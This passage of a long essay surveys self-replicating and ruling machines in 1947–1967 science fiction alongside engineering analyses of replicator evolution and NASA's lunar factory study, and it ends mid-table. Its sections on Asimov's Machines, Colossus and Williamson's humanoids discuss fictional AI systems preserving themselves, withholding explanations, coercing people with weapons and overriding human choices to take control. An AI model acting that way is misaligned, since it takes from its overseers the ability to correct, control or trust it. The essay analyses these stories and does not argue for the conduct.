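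Deliberate redesign goes well beyond von Neumann's scheme, in which the description changes only by accident. It could also work much faster, since a designer can discard a bad idea before building it. But the factories would need battlefield reports on how earlier models had performed, some way to test prototypes, and enough understanding of human pity to invent the teddy bear. Dick describes none of this, and Tasso says there seems to be little communication even between the varieties, each of which comes from a different factory. The Americans have used claws for less than a year, and in that time the factories have gone from making clumsy spheres to making robots that can hold a conversation and play cards. Every new model would need new moulds, cutting tools and assembly steps, which would take time to prepare even if the design were perfect.

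The crabs evolve by natural selection. Copying introduces small errors, and the crabs that compete best for metal leave more offspring. The island experiment depends on combining self-replication with evolution, and *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) traces the history of both ideas in machines. The experiment's weakness is that it allows too little time. Von Neumann expected most random changes to stop a machine from reproducing, and a few hundred crabs descended from one ancestor have had only about nine generations in which to produce a useful change. Selection could favour size or aggression in that time if the crabs already varied in them, but it would be unlikely to produce a new organ.

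Cookling's larger mistake is misjudging what the contest rewards. He wants a crab that will destroy tanks and guns, but the crabs that survive are the ones that beat other crabs to the metal. Those abilities overlap while there are ingots to find. Once the ingots run out, the largest source of metal on the island is other crabs, so the contest favours crabs that are good at eating each other. Such a crab would be a poor weapon to drop on an enemy, and it would also go after the metal in Cookling's mouth.

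*Second Variety* ends similarly for a different reason. The Americans wanted to kill Soviet soldiers, but they built claws, machines that seek warmth, and wrist tabs to protect their own side. When the factories find a way around the tabs, they remove the protection and leave the original task unchanged. Rudi, a Polish soldier who has survived, insists that the claws are only doing the job they were designed for. He is right until the factories begin arming against each other, which nobody asked for and Dick doesn't explain.

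The factories in *Autofac*, by contrast, hardly drift from their purpose of keeping people supplied. They continue long after people have stopped wanting them to. Their reproduction at the end is new behaviour, but it follows from the command to keep producing when the old sites are failing. This makes the story more troubling for an engineer than one in which machines malfunction, because even a closer check against the specification would have found no fault.

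### The parts nobody makes

The stories about these machines all skip the long series of industrial steps between metal and a working component. When Hendricks opens the head of the dead Klaus, he finds "miniature tubes" and wires as fine as hair. Every vacuum tube needs glass, a filament, a coating that gives off electrons when hot, and a pump good enough to remove nearly all the air. In the 1950s, specialist firms supplied each of these. A claw factory would have to do all of this work itself, in a sealed plant designed to make bombs.

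Dneprov's crab has three metals to build with, and they could make more of its parts than one might expect. Iron is the right metal for motors and magnets, and copper for their windings. Zinc and copper in salt water make a simple battery, and the crab does drink soon after it starts up. The dark red crystal in its mirror could be a red oxide of copper, which manufacturers used in early light cells. But the crab also needs a lens, which these metals cannot make, as well as insulation, lubricants and some kind of brain. Its tools would have to cut metal as hard as the tools themselves. Each crab would also have to cut its offspring's gears with claws that were already wearing out, and most of the resulting errors would be badly fitting parts, which competition between crabs could not turn into improvements.

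Repair gets equally little attention. The claws' ability to mend themselves is mentioned in one sentence and never shown. Repair matters much more for a buried factory than for the crabs, which can replace destroyed ones for as long as the metal lasts. The factory has to keep working for years and would need to make new presses and furnaces for itself as well as its products.

Of these machines, the *Autofac* network looks most like an industry. It has separate factories with their own territories, collecting machines and trucks, which is close to Butler's idea that a complicated machine is a city or society. In the last scene, however, all of this fits inside a capsule. The story probably kept the convention of complete manufacture in one small place because it gives the characters a single object to find.

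### War plants and the automation debate

Dick's agent received the manuscript of *Second Variety* in October 1952, a few weeks before the United States tested the first hydrogen bomb. The war in the story has features that its first readers would have recognised, including bombers that circle for years before it starts and industry that survives by going underground. In two conversations, American soldiers defend the claws by saying that the Russians would otherwise have invented them. By the end, the varieties of weapon that the factories produce are in a similar arms race, each facing rivals that are also arming.

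The manuscript of *Autofac* followed in October 1954, when people in Detroit and Washington were arguing about automation, mostly about its effect on wages and jobs. Ford had set up an automation department in 1947. In 1949 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned the head of the car workers' union that automatic factories would cause disastrous unemployment. A committee of the US Congress held hearings on automation in October 1955, within weeks of the story's publication. The magazine's teaser for the story, quoted in Design World, described the worry that man's "own machines cut the ground out from under him", and Dick took this almost literally. His survivors have no shortage of goods at first, but they are losing the ore they would need to run an industry of their own.

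Critics have also read *Autofac* as a story about consumption, in which planned obsolescence and trained buying habits sustain pointless production. The novelist Thomas Disch thought it one of the earliest ecological warnings in science fiction. Dick mentioned this opinion in a note from the 1970s, but said he had instead been thinking that fully automated factories might begin to show the survival instinct of living things and arrive at similar solutions. His explanation fits the seeds better, while the ecological reading fits the first half of the story, in which the danger is that production never stops.

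Dneprov wrote in the Soviet Union, where ideologists had denounced cybernetics as a capitalist pseudoscience until the mid-1950s. The field had only recently become respectable when he published his story about a self-reproducing automaton. The automaton's inventor is an engineer with Admiralty connections who lies and treats his assistant with contempt. Soviet readers could enjoy the science and disapprove of the Western militarist who misuses it. As in *Second Variety*, small self-reproducing weapons turn on their makers' side, but the resemblance alone does not show that Dneprov had read Dick.

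There is also no good evidence that Dick knew von Neumann's theory of automata when he wrote these stories. He could have come across von Neumann's lecture, which had been in print since 1951, but Kemeny's popular account didn't appear until 1955, after Dick had sent off both manuscripts. He didn't need the theory for the plots, because automatic factories were already in the news and anyone could see that a factory might make other factories.

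By 1968 Sladek could treat the subject as farce. In his novel, a failing toy company builds a machine that might consume the country, mainly because the government will pay for it.

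## Stories of machines left alone after their makers, 1950–1967

In Ray Bradbury's "There Will Come Soft Rains", which Collier's magazine printed in 1950, an automated house in California keeps serving a family that a nuclear explosion has killed. It cooks breakfast, reads out the date and the bills due, and runs the baths. The house has nine thousand robot attendants, according to City Tech OpenLab's *Ray Bradbury, “There Will Come Soft Rains” (1954)* (2017). Some are mechanical mice that clean the floors, and when the family's dog comes home and dies, they haul the body to the incinerator.

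The robots do only housework, and none of them can repair the house. One night a falling branch smashes the kitchen window and spills cleaning solvent over the stove, starting a fire. The house shuts its doors against the fire and sprays water from the ceilings, but the tank soon runs dry because it has been filling unused baths for days. The fire then reaches the attic and destroys the equipment that controls the pumps. By morning only one wall is left, with a voice inside it repeating the date.

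Bradbury doesn't explain where the house gets its electricity, but since the city is rubble, it must have its own supply. Even unlimited power would not save a machine that cannot repair itself. If the chance of an accident destroying the house is 5% in any year, the chance that the house lasts *n* years is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below half after 14 years. A repair crew could reduce the yearly risk but not eliminate it. Machines can outlast such accidents indefinitely only as a population that builds new members at least as fast as it loses old ones.

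### Warships that still follow orders

Fred Saberhagen's berserkers form such a population, although the first one shows no sign of it. *Without a Thought* (Saberhagen, 1963) describes a lifeless fortress with a cross-section not much smaller than New Jersey. It is one of many left over from a war between unknown interstellar empires, and its builders, long dead, had ordered it to destroy anything that lived. Earlier battles have melted lakes of slag on its hull. It can detect that the damage has weakened it but apparently cannot reverse the decline. A thousand years before, it would easily have beaten the kind of ships that now destroy it.

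Saberhagen invented the berserker on the spur of the moment to justify the puzzle in that story, according to the encyclopaedia article *Berserker (novel series)*. The wider series, whose first collection appeared in 1967, adds automated bases that build more and deadlier berserkers as needed. A Medley of Potpourri (2019) describes these repair and construction bases as the size of asteroids. The series could hardly have continued without them, because every human victory would shrink a fixed stock of warships. The berserkers' designs improve, but their order to kill stays the same long after both sides in the original war have died out.

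The puzzle in the first story happens to illustrate selection. The pilot Del Murray must convince the berserker that his mind is still working while its beam disables him. He gives his trained animal a couple of hundred small boxes, one for each position in a simplified game of draughts. Each box holds beads whose colours stand for the possible moves. The animal draws a bead without looking and plays that move. After a lost game it throws away the beads it used. The bad moves gradually disappear, and within hours the animal plays perfectly without understanding the game.

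But this method can't produce a new move, because Murray put every possible move into the boxes at the start. A machine population can acquire abilities that its makers never gave it only if something also creates new variations and parents pass them on.

### Rafts that eat other rafts

In Poul Anderson's "Epilogue" (1962), a starship carrying fifty couples malfunctions and returns to Earth three billion years after it left (Poul Anderson Appreciation, *Epilogue*, 2013). Life has died out, and machines have evolved in its place.

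Their ancestors were sea rafts, which *How Robotic Evolution Began* (Poul Anderson's Cosmic Environments, 2013) describes as motorised floating boxes with solar batteries and navigation equipment. The rafts extracted minerals from sea water, delivered them to depots on shore and went back for more, while repairing themselves and assembling duplicates. According to Poul Anderson Appreciation, Anderson later wrote that he had based them on a suggestion by von Neumann in Scientific American. He may have been thinking of Moore's article in the same magazine, since the rafts closely resemble Moore's sun-powered machines, which drew their materials from sea water.

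Each raft held an electronic template of its own design, and hard radiation altered some of these templates. Rafts passed the altered templates on to their duplicates, so the changes were heritable in the way von Neumann had described. Selection then depended on the supply of metal. In the first successful mutation, a raft took its metal from other rafts instead of from the sea. Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Machine Evolution* (2024) identifies this as the origin of predators. Over hundreds of millions of years, the machines moved ashore and diversified.

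Such a mutation would make copper much easier to obtain. Sea water is fairly rich in magnesium, but it contains only about 0.2 micrograms of copper per kilogram. To collect 10 kilograms of copper for its wiring, a raft would have to process roughly 50 million tonnes of water, even if it extracted all the copper. A predator could get the same amount from one victim, already refined. It would need tools to cut up the victim, but a raft that repairs itself and builds duplicates presumably has some.

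Predators also have to catch their prey. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013), a study of self-copying spacecraft, concluded that mutant probes that hunt normal ones would have difficulty catching them, because all the probes travel at the same top speed and keep spreading outward. Anderson's rafts are much easier targets because they keep returning to the same depots.

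An even simpler first mutation could have been the loss of the instruction to deliver metal to the depots, since breaking an instruction is much easier than acquiring a new way to feed. After everyone was dead, the delivered metal no longer helped the rafts reproduce. A raft that stopped delivering could have put all its metal into duplicates.

### The cloud on Regis III

The machines in Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964) have also evolved for a very long time, but they have become smaller and simpler. The spaceship *Invincible* lands on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to another ship, the *Condor*. The crew discovers tiny, insect-like machines that are harmless singly or in small groups. When threatened, they gather into a huge swarm that gives off blasts of electromagnetic radiation. As *'The Invincible' by Stanisław Lem* (2019) explains, one blast had wiped the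 memories of the *Condor*'s crew and left them as helpless as babies. The swarm also scrambles the electronic brain of the *Invincible*'s most powerful robot, an armoured giant called the Cyclops, and the crew has to destroy the robot.

Lauda, a scientist on board, proposes that an alien ship landed on Regis III millions of years earlier and that its automata survived after its passengers died. The MIT Press Reader's *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life* describes how the automata then competed with the native life and with other kinds of automata. They could build modified copies of themselves, so designs varied and successful ones persisted. In EBSCO's account, solar power and miniaturisation gave the ancestors of the present swarm their advantage.

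Moore's geometry supports Lem's idea that small machines have an advantage. If a sun-powered machine a metre long took a year to collect the energy for a copy, a similar one a millimetre long would take about nine hours. Unlike the Cyclops, which has only one brain, a swarm can also lose half its members and keep working.

It is hard to fit a factory into something so small. Von Neumann guessed that a machine able to build its equal would need millions of parts. If a one-millimetre cube holds a million of them, each part is about a hundredth of a millimetre across, much thinner than a hair. The machine has to make every one. Lem never shows how his machines do this. They might reproduce only as a swarm, with different members making different parts, but then the swarm would have to carry the full description of its machines somewhere.

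### Copying without errors

Anderson and Lem both assume that machines that copy themselves will evolve. An engineer who wants a dependable product would try to prevent this. Freitas and Merkle set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection: replicators must multiply, offspring must resemble their parents, and the resemblance must be imperfect. They recommend removing the third. One way to do this is with a checksum, a short number that a machine calculates from its whole description. If a copy of the description gives a different number, construction stops.

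How well this could work depends on the number of errors to catch. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), considered a self-replicating machine for the Moon. They report that spacecraft engineers routinely achieve an error rate of one bit in a billion, and they propose one in a million billion for the replicator. Suppose the machine's description is 10 billion bits long, a little over a gigabyte. At the routine rate, every copy would contain about ten errors. At the proposed rate, one copy in 100,000 would contain any, so a population of a million would include about ten altered machines. A 64-bit checksum would miss random damage about once in 18 billion billion cases.

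The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that even the errors that get through would usually lead nowhere. He used an equation by the geneticist George Price, which in its simplest form is

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)

Here *z* is some characteristic, such as a raft's speed, and *w* is relative fitness, a machine's number of offspring compared with the average. The covariance measures how much the two vary together. The average value of *z* changes from one generation to the next only to the extent that machines with more of it leave more offspring. If nearly all the machines are identical, selection can barely change the average.

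Yudkowsky imagined a microscopic device that copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a defective one that takes only 999.99999 seconds. The defective line would need about 100 million doublings to double its share of the population. But after 170 doublings, a single device would have more descendants than there are atoms in the Earth, so the material would run out long before selection had a noticeable effect. After that, evolution would continue only if machines kept dying and others reused their material. Yudkowsky doubted that his durable devices would die often enough, but Anderson's rafts, which sink, corrode and get eaten, easily could.

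The same equation raises a problem for Lem's swarm. A trait that saves every member of a population equally does not become more common, because it gives its owners no advantage over the rest. If the swarm protects all the machines on Regis III, one that stays out of the fighting gets the protection without the risk. Fighting for the swarm can still spread if separate swarms compete and each consists mostly of close copies, because the machines that benefit are then mostly ones that fight. Lem's automata did fight other kinds, so his outcome is possible if this extra condition holds.

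### Designs that break

An altered machine must also work. Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* (2009) summarises the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler's argument that evolution requires designs that can tolerate small, uncoordinated changes and remain competitive after each one. Living bodies often tolerate such changes. If a bone grows longer, the muscle and skin around it adjust. In a machine, a wider pipe is useless unless the fittings, valves and supports also change. Drexler concluded, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, that building a machine able to evolve would be a separate and difficult goal.

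Foresight Institute's *organic vs machine evolution* replies that evolution acts on the machine's description, so a rigid body need not prevent it. If the description gives the pipe's width once and a program calculates the size of every matching part, changing that one number resizes them all together. Engineers already design this way because it saves work, so they could make a machine more evolvable without intending to.

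Experiments with self-copying computer programs also show that evolvability can arise easily. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) tested 170 replicators found among three billion random sequences in Avida, a digital world in which programs compete and mutate. *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (2015) reports that almost all of them could evolve, both by copying themselves better and by acquiring useful new functions. But Avida supplies the mutations and runs whatever code results. A raft with a random change to its motor would still have to float and steer, and the check on its template would normally have stopped it from being built.

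### Worn tools and broken brakes

A checksum protects the blueprint but not the machine that builds from it. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, who warned of "physical mutation", in which a badly made robot arm tends to build arms with the same fault even though the blueprint is unchanged.

Such faults may lead to decay rather than evolution. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, modelled self-copying space probes that lose a fixed share of their function with every generation. If each copy works 95% as well as its parent, function after *n* generations is 0.95ⁿ, even if the software never changes. It falls to 10%, the level at which Kowald assumed reproduction stops, after 45 generations.

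Kowald acknowledged that this is a toy model and that sufficiently accurate manufacture avoids the collapse, as it does in living cells. He argued that designers would choose less accuracy because it makes probes faster to build and because designers would not care about the distant future. That reasoning doesn't apply to machines whose purpose is to last. Such machines could also check their parts against something that does not wear out, such as a wavelength of light, so that faults would not accumulate over generations. Kowald also gave every probe the same rate of decline. If some lines made better copies than others, selection would eliminate the worse lines first.

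The more serious objection is that dangerous change need not involve building anything new. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay imagines devices that replicate until a separate circuit stops them. If one device produces offspring without a working circuit, those offspring multiply without limit. This takes one step of selection, not the long series of improvements that Yudkowsky thought unlikely. The raft that stops delivering its metal is an example of such a change.

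Radiation can also damage a raft's checker so that it approves everything. The raft may then build a duplicate with an altered description, but the duplicate will normally have a sound checker, which detects the error and stops the line there. An unchecked line can start only if the alteration is in the part of the description that specifies the checker. That is a rare coincidence, but it has to happen only once in the history of the rafts for the descendants to mutate freely.

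Cancer begins in a similar way, since it favours cells that have lost the ability to repair their genes. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) proposed giving each machine a counter that limits how many generations it can produce, modelled on the one in human cells, but found the counter vulnerable to the same kind of runaway. Even if the counter worked, fifty doublings, about the limit for a human cell, would turn one machine into about a million billion.

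The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that no wise civilisation would build self-copying probes, because the risk of mutation was too great. The physicist Frank Tipler had already acknowledged the danger but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can build in restrictions against faulty reproduction. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) supports Tipler's view, citing how rarely undetected memory errors occur in the world's computers. But people maintain those computers and discard them after a few years. Ellery and Eiben wrote that their error correction would effectively halt evolution, but also that it might only slow it, because copying errors will eventually arise if the population keeps growing.

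On this evidence, Anderson's machine ecology is possible but far from inevitable. Rafts with unprotected templates in a radioactive sea would certainly vary, and in three billion years a few variants might succeed. Well-protected rafts would more likely stay the same for a very long time, with an occasional line escaping its limits. Lem's automata could change without relying on random errors if they redesigned their offspring deliberately, because they could calculate a new checksum for each new design.

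Perfect copying would also have doomed the rafts eventually, because they could not have adapted to the loss of the sea. The Sun is slowly growing brighter and will probably boil away the oceans in one or two billion years, well before Anderson's travellers come home.

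## Stories of machines that rule through people, 1947–1967

Anderson's rafts and Lem's swarm had to do everything for themselves because nobody else was left. In many other stories of the period, the machine that takes over never builds a second machine and doesn't need to, because people still do the mining, building and repairs. By controlling these people, it also gains their mines, power stations and spare parts, without needing robots to run them.

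A machine that rules through people needs some way to control them. In three of five well-known stories from these two decades, that control comes from service, dependence or threats, and the other two stories don't explain it.

### Robots that do all the work

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947), a man named Underhill sells household androids in the town of Two Rivers. The androids are clumsy and can't recharge their own batteries or reset their own relays. Walking home one afternoon, he finds small black robots called humanoids running their own showroom in a building that wasn't there the week before. Their motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm", and they tell him they "require no human service".

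The humanoids need property, at least at first, and they get it legally. Each owner signs over everything he has in exchange for their service. The humanoids also deposit a large sum at Underhill's bank, which promptly refuses him another loan. By the end of the next day, they are serving in the drugstore, driving the delivery truck and helping the police. They offer free trials in every home, but one of them tells Underhill, "You have no choice, really," when he refuses to sign.

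All the humanoids are parts of one machine. A plant called Humanoid Central, on the planet Wing IV, 109 light years away, does their thinking and sends them power from atomic fission, so a body needs no brain or fuel of its own. Losing a body matters little, and new ones arrive from Wing IV in crates. Williamson makes this possible with an invented force that travels instantly and weakens in proportion to distance, not to its square. Even then, its effect in Two Rivers would be about a million-billionth of its effect one kilometre from the source, and he doesn't explain how enough power to move a robot could arrive.

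The arrangement also gives an enemy a single target. Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, invented the humanoids and is secretly building a weapon against Central in the flat above the garage, but the weapon fails. Williamson never shows the mines and factories on Wing IV, so readers have to assume that the humanoids are self-sufficient.

Their service soon becomes compulsory. They ban people from driving because they consider it too dangerous, and according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, they forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* explains that they also operate on the brains of people who resist, to remove the wish to rebel and even the memory of rebelling. The story's title refers to the last scene, in which Underhill sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do. Williamson continued the idea in a novel, *The Humanoids*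 (1949), which Kirkus Reviews considers more hopeful, though its hero accepts the robots in the end.

Of the five rulers, only the humanoids take work away from people. This also secures their position, because people lose skills they don't practise. The people of Two Rivers would lose the knowledge they needed by retiring, whereas the robots in *R.U.R.* lost it by killing the engineers. If the humanoids were switched off after a generation or two, the remaining population might never have run a power station.

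### Planners that people cannot do without

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), four giant computers called the Machines plan the Earth's economy in 2052, one for each region. They calculate how much steel to make and where to put factories, but rely on people for physical work. Miners dig mercury at Almaden in Spain, engineers cut a canal across Mexico, and workers in Tientsin tend vats of edible yeast. The Machines have no police, and Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, says, "There is no way the Machine can enforce obedience to its dictates."

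People obey the Machines because the advice is good, and also because some people have come to depend on it. The head of the Tropic Region says of his Machine, "We could do without it, if we had to," and he may be right, since his region has fertile soil and untouched coal and oil. The Eastern Region could not safely switch its Machine off. It has 1.7 billion people, and its yeast industry has grown twentyfold in the decade since the Machine began serious work. The industry raises more than 2,000 strains of yeast, many of them bred for flavour and no longer able to live on salts and sugar. One strain needs seventeen different amino acids. The region's head mentions all this to excuse a few layoffs, and doesn't seem to notice that it also shows how much the East depends on its Machine.

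Byerley is worried because the plans have begun to go slightly wrong. There is a surplus of 20,000 tons of steel, and the canal is two months late. A Deseret News (2026) article that rereads the story in light of present-day AI describes the Machines as "starting to glitch", and Byerley at first fears some kind of error. He then decides that people are ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he suspects members of the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who want to get rid of the Machines.

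Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, replies that disobedience can't explain the errors, because the Machines allow for it. Suppose a steel director always makes 10% more than his Machine tells him to. If the Machine wants 110,000 tons, it tells him to make 100,000. His disobedience becomes part of the data, and the result is what the Machine intended. The surplus must also be intended. Calvin then points out that two members of the Society have suffered from the errors, an iodine manufacturer who has lost his factory and an engineer who has left the canal, and that directors of World Steel are losing control of the industry. The Machines have concluded that economic disruption harms humanity and that destroying them would cause a great deal of it. "Their first care, therefore, is to preserve themselves, for us," she says.

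Calvin's argument works only if the disobedience is predictable. A director who knew about the correction could toss a coin to decide whether to follow an order, and the Machine could correct his output only on average, so secrecy helps the Machines. When Byerley asks his own Machine about the steel, it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin, who admits that her whole theory is a guess, thinks it is sparing human pride, but an explanation would also have taught its opponents how to resist.

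Asimov is unusually careful about what the Machines cannot do. In his story, the cotton industry still employs buyers who judge a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it and touching it with their tongues. They can't say what they are testing for, so nobody can turn their skill into data. This is tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have but never write down. A planner that works through people can use this knowledge without having it, but one that replaced the buyers with robots would first have to find out what the buyers know.

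People have less control over the design of the Machines. Mathematicians spent years designing one electronic brain, then used it to help design a more complicated one, and the Machines are the result of ten such steps. No human can now check the result. People can still refuse to build or repair a Machine, but by Calvin's reasoning any executive likely to refuse would already have lost his job. She says the Machines have "absolute control of our economy".

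### A computer with missiles

D. F. Jones, a former Royal Navy commander, wrote about a computer that rules by force in his novel *Colossus* (1966). The President of the United States of North America gives Colossus, which is sealed inside the Rocky Mountains, control of the country's nuclear weapons. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two demand a link. When the frightened governments cut it, the computers launch missiles, and the governments give in. Colossus then starts giving orders to Charles Forbin, the scientist who led its construction. People have to give it a voice, install equipment for watching Forbin, and prepare the Isle of Wight for a larger computer.

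By coercing people, Colossus gains a complete industry at once, including the cement works and electronics factories that the new computer needs. This is fast because Colossus needs no robots and the workers already have their skills, tools and suppliers. Some present-day accounts of AI takeover also have an AI directing or threatening human workers.

Colossus threatens people with weapons that people must maintain. Scientists in the novel try to disable the missiles during routine servicing, but Colossus finds out and punishes them with a nuclear explosion. Fear may keep technicians at work, but a computer under a mountain must still be able to tell good work from bad. It also couldn't lock the technicians out, because most modern warheads contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, half of which decays in about twelve years. Unless somebody replaced it, the arsenal would slowly become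 less dangerous. In the 1970 film, Colossus has its own nuclear reactor, so nobody can cut off its electricity, but a reactor also eventually needs fresh fuel and spare parts.

Colossus also loses by carrying out a threat, because the city it destroys contains workers and factories it could have used. If the whole world refused to obey, Colossus would have to give way or destroy the people who maintain it. It can rule because no country wants to refuse first. A government that resists alone loses a city, so each has a reason to wait for another to take the risk. People could resist successfully only by acting together, which is hard to arrange while Colossus is listening.

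Jones seems to have recognised that fear is an inefficient way to govern. In *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), set five years later, many people worship the computer. Worshippers need less watching than prisoners and are less likely to sabotage missiles.

### A newborn network and a war computer

Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" begins with every telephone in the world ringing at 1.50 in the morning, Greenwich time. (The story is usually dated to the mid-1960s, but History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* lists it under 1961.) Telephone engineers discuss the call over the following day and begin to suspect that the world's exchanges, newly joined by satellite, now have enough connections to work like a brain. In a summary by the journalist John Markoff, quoted by History of Information, the network then acts like a newborn baby and causes global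 chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems.

The network gives people no orders, offers or threats, yet it depends on them to maintain the cables, switches and power supplies it is made of. The comparison with a baby is better than it looks, because a baby also survives only if others look after it. If the network wrecks the transport system, repair crews and fuel deliveries stop. If the chaos also drove operators out of the power stations' control rooms, the network would soon lose power. Clarke's last line implies that humanity is finished, but the story ends before the network would need its first replacement part.

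In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", published in the magazine *IF* in March 1967, the great powers build underground computers to manage the fighting in a third world war. One of the computers, AM, becomes conscious, absorbs the others and kills everyone except four men and a woman. It has kept these five alive inside its complex for 109 years to torture them, and they do no work for it.

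AM is therefore the only one of the five rulers with no human workforce left to fall back on, and it would need a lot of upkeep. In a speech quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*, AM says it contains 387.44 million miles of printed circuits. If the copper tracks were a millimetre wide and of ordinary thickness, they would weigh about 200,000 tonnes, roughly two weeks' output from the world's copper mines in the 1960s, so getting the metal would not be very hard. Replacing the circuits would be harder, because if they lasted twenty years on average, AM would have to make and install about 53,000 miles of new ones every day, enough to go twice round the Earth.

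Ellison gives one hint that AM replaces its old parts. On a journey through the complex, the captives cross a valley of rusting computer banks that AM has discarded. They never see a factory or a repair robot. AM can also raise storms, create monsters and keep human bodies from ageing, and readers who accept those powers will probably accept that it can make circuit boards. The story works as horror, but it takes for granted that AM can maintain itself, which is the ability a machine would need most after killing everyone.

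### Obedience, war aims and hatred

Williamson wrote "With Folded Hands" soon after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he worried that well-intentioned inventions might prove disastrous. His humanoids never break their instructions. Their motto puts obedience before protection, but in practice they always put protection first. Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which *Perfect Servants* compares with the motto, make that priority explicit. A robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm, and it must obey orders unless they conflict with that rule. If driving a car and being unhappy both count as harm, a robot can refuse almost any order without breaking the laws.

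The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" reason the same way but replace "a human being" with "humanity", which allows them to ruin a few careers for the general good. William H. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, treats "With Folded Hands" as an example of how science fiction writers answer one another's stories. Asimov's story, published three years later, can be read as part of the same exchange. When Byerley calls the rule of the Machines horrible, Calvin replies, "Perhaps how wonderful!" She has not shown that the Machines are right about what is good for people, and she says herself that only they know.

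Colossus pursues the Cold War aim its makers gave it, to prevent a nuclear attack, and two computers that control all the missiles can do that. AM also began with a military task, but it came to hate people because they had given it a mind and no way to use it except for war. Clarke's network has no clear motive.

Critics have looked at these motives more closely than at the machines' upkeep. Kanta Dihal, in an essay in *AI Narratives* (2020), reads stories of robot rebellion as stories of slave revolt. That reading fits *R.U.R.* very well and AM fairly well, but the humanoids take over without disobeying anyone, and in *Colossus* people end up doing forced labour. Patricia Warrick complained in *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* (1980) that much post-war fiction about computers was badly informed about real ones. Asimov's cotton buyers are an exception, since he had thought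 about which jobs a computer of the time could not do and why.

A ruling machine's motive also affects how much the writer has to explain about its upkeep. Asimov's Machines want people to be healthy and employed, which serves their own material needs because those people keep them running. Colossus cares much less about individuals, but it needs enough technicians alive to maintain it. Butler had expected machines to treat people well for much the same reason. AM hates the people it would otherwise need, so Ellison could let it kill almost everyone only by assuming that it could already maintain itself.

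## How much of itself a factory can make

The ruling machines in these stories could order people to dig ore and make parts. Engineers who have tried to design a self-copying factory have had to find a source for every part, and most have put the factory on the Moon. Launching machinery from Earth is expensive, so a lunar factory that could make most of a second one would save a lot of money, and rockets could bring the rest. A machine population that had outlived people would have no one to send the rest, so the parts that the lunar engineers planned to import would matter most to it.

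### Imports and doublings

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, considers closure in matter, energy and information separately, because a factory can do well on one and badly on another. A factory that makes all its own parts but runs on electricity from outside lacks energy closure. One that mines, smelts and assembles everything on site still lacks information closure if operators on Earth control it by radio.

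Closure by mass determines the freight bill. Suppose a seed of mass *M* can make a fraction *c* of the mass of its own copy. Each copy then needs (1 − *c*)*M* from outside. After *n* doublings there are 2ⁿ factories, all but one of them copies, so total imports are

(1 − *c*)*M*(2ⁿ − 1)

A 100-tonne seed with 96% closure needs 4 tonnes of imports per copy. Ten doublings produce 1,023 copies and require about 4,090 tonnes of imports, roughly forty times the mass of the original seed. The last doubling takes half of that. In a Space Studies Institute plan described in *Space Solar Power Review*, Earth supplied 10% of the mass of each copy. At that rate, ten doublings would take 10,230 tonnes of imports.

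Imports continue after growth stops, because factories wear out. If each of 1,024 factories lasts 20 years, about 51 need replacing every year, which takes about 205 tonnes of imported parts. Factories with no supplier could run on a stockpile for a while, but doubling the stockpile would let their number double only once more.

A factory with 96% closure may still be unable to copy itself, because the scarcest part sets the limit, as it did for Dneprov's crabs. Without chips, nothing would control the furnaces, pipes and motors that make up the other 96 tonnes. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) describes a spacecraft of under 100 kilograms that would print its offspring's mechanical parts in space but carry their electronics from Earth. If it carried ten sets of electronics, it could have at most ten descendants, however much metal it found.

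NASA called such light, hard-to-make imports "vitamin parts" and gave microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. Its report also gives the often-repeated estimate that 90 to 96% closure is attainable. That estimate came from earlier studies of space factories that made other products rather than copies of themselves, so it is weak evidence about a factory that must also make its own furnaces and machine tools.

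### The lunar factory of 1980

Robert Frosch, then head of NASA, was keen on self-copying machines. In 1979 a working group that he often joined considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group calculated that 100 tonnes of ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years, while self-copying machinery would take less than 20 years. The leaders of the 1980 summer study still preferred to avoid the subject. Frosch visited and insisted on it, and four participants, including Freitas, broke away to form their own team.

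The team's most detailed design starts with a 100-tonne seed. After landing, robots spend a year unpacking it and laying a round floor, 120 metres across, of melted lunar soil. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the floor and carry soil to a chemical plant, which separates it into elements. Other machines cast and cut parts, and robots assemble them. Solar cells on a light frame cover the whole site, and the factory grows outward. The team estimated the masses needed to produce 100 tonnes of machinery a year.

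| Part of the seed | Mass in tonnes | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | Extracts elements and makes process chemicals |
| Parts fabrication | 0.14–20.4 | Makes parts from metal and basalt, and electronics |
| Solar canopy | 22 | Supplies electricity |
| Paving robots | 12 | Melt soil into foundation slabs |
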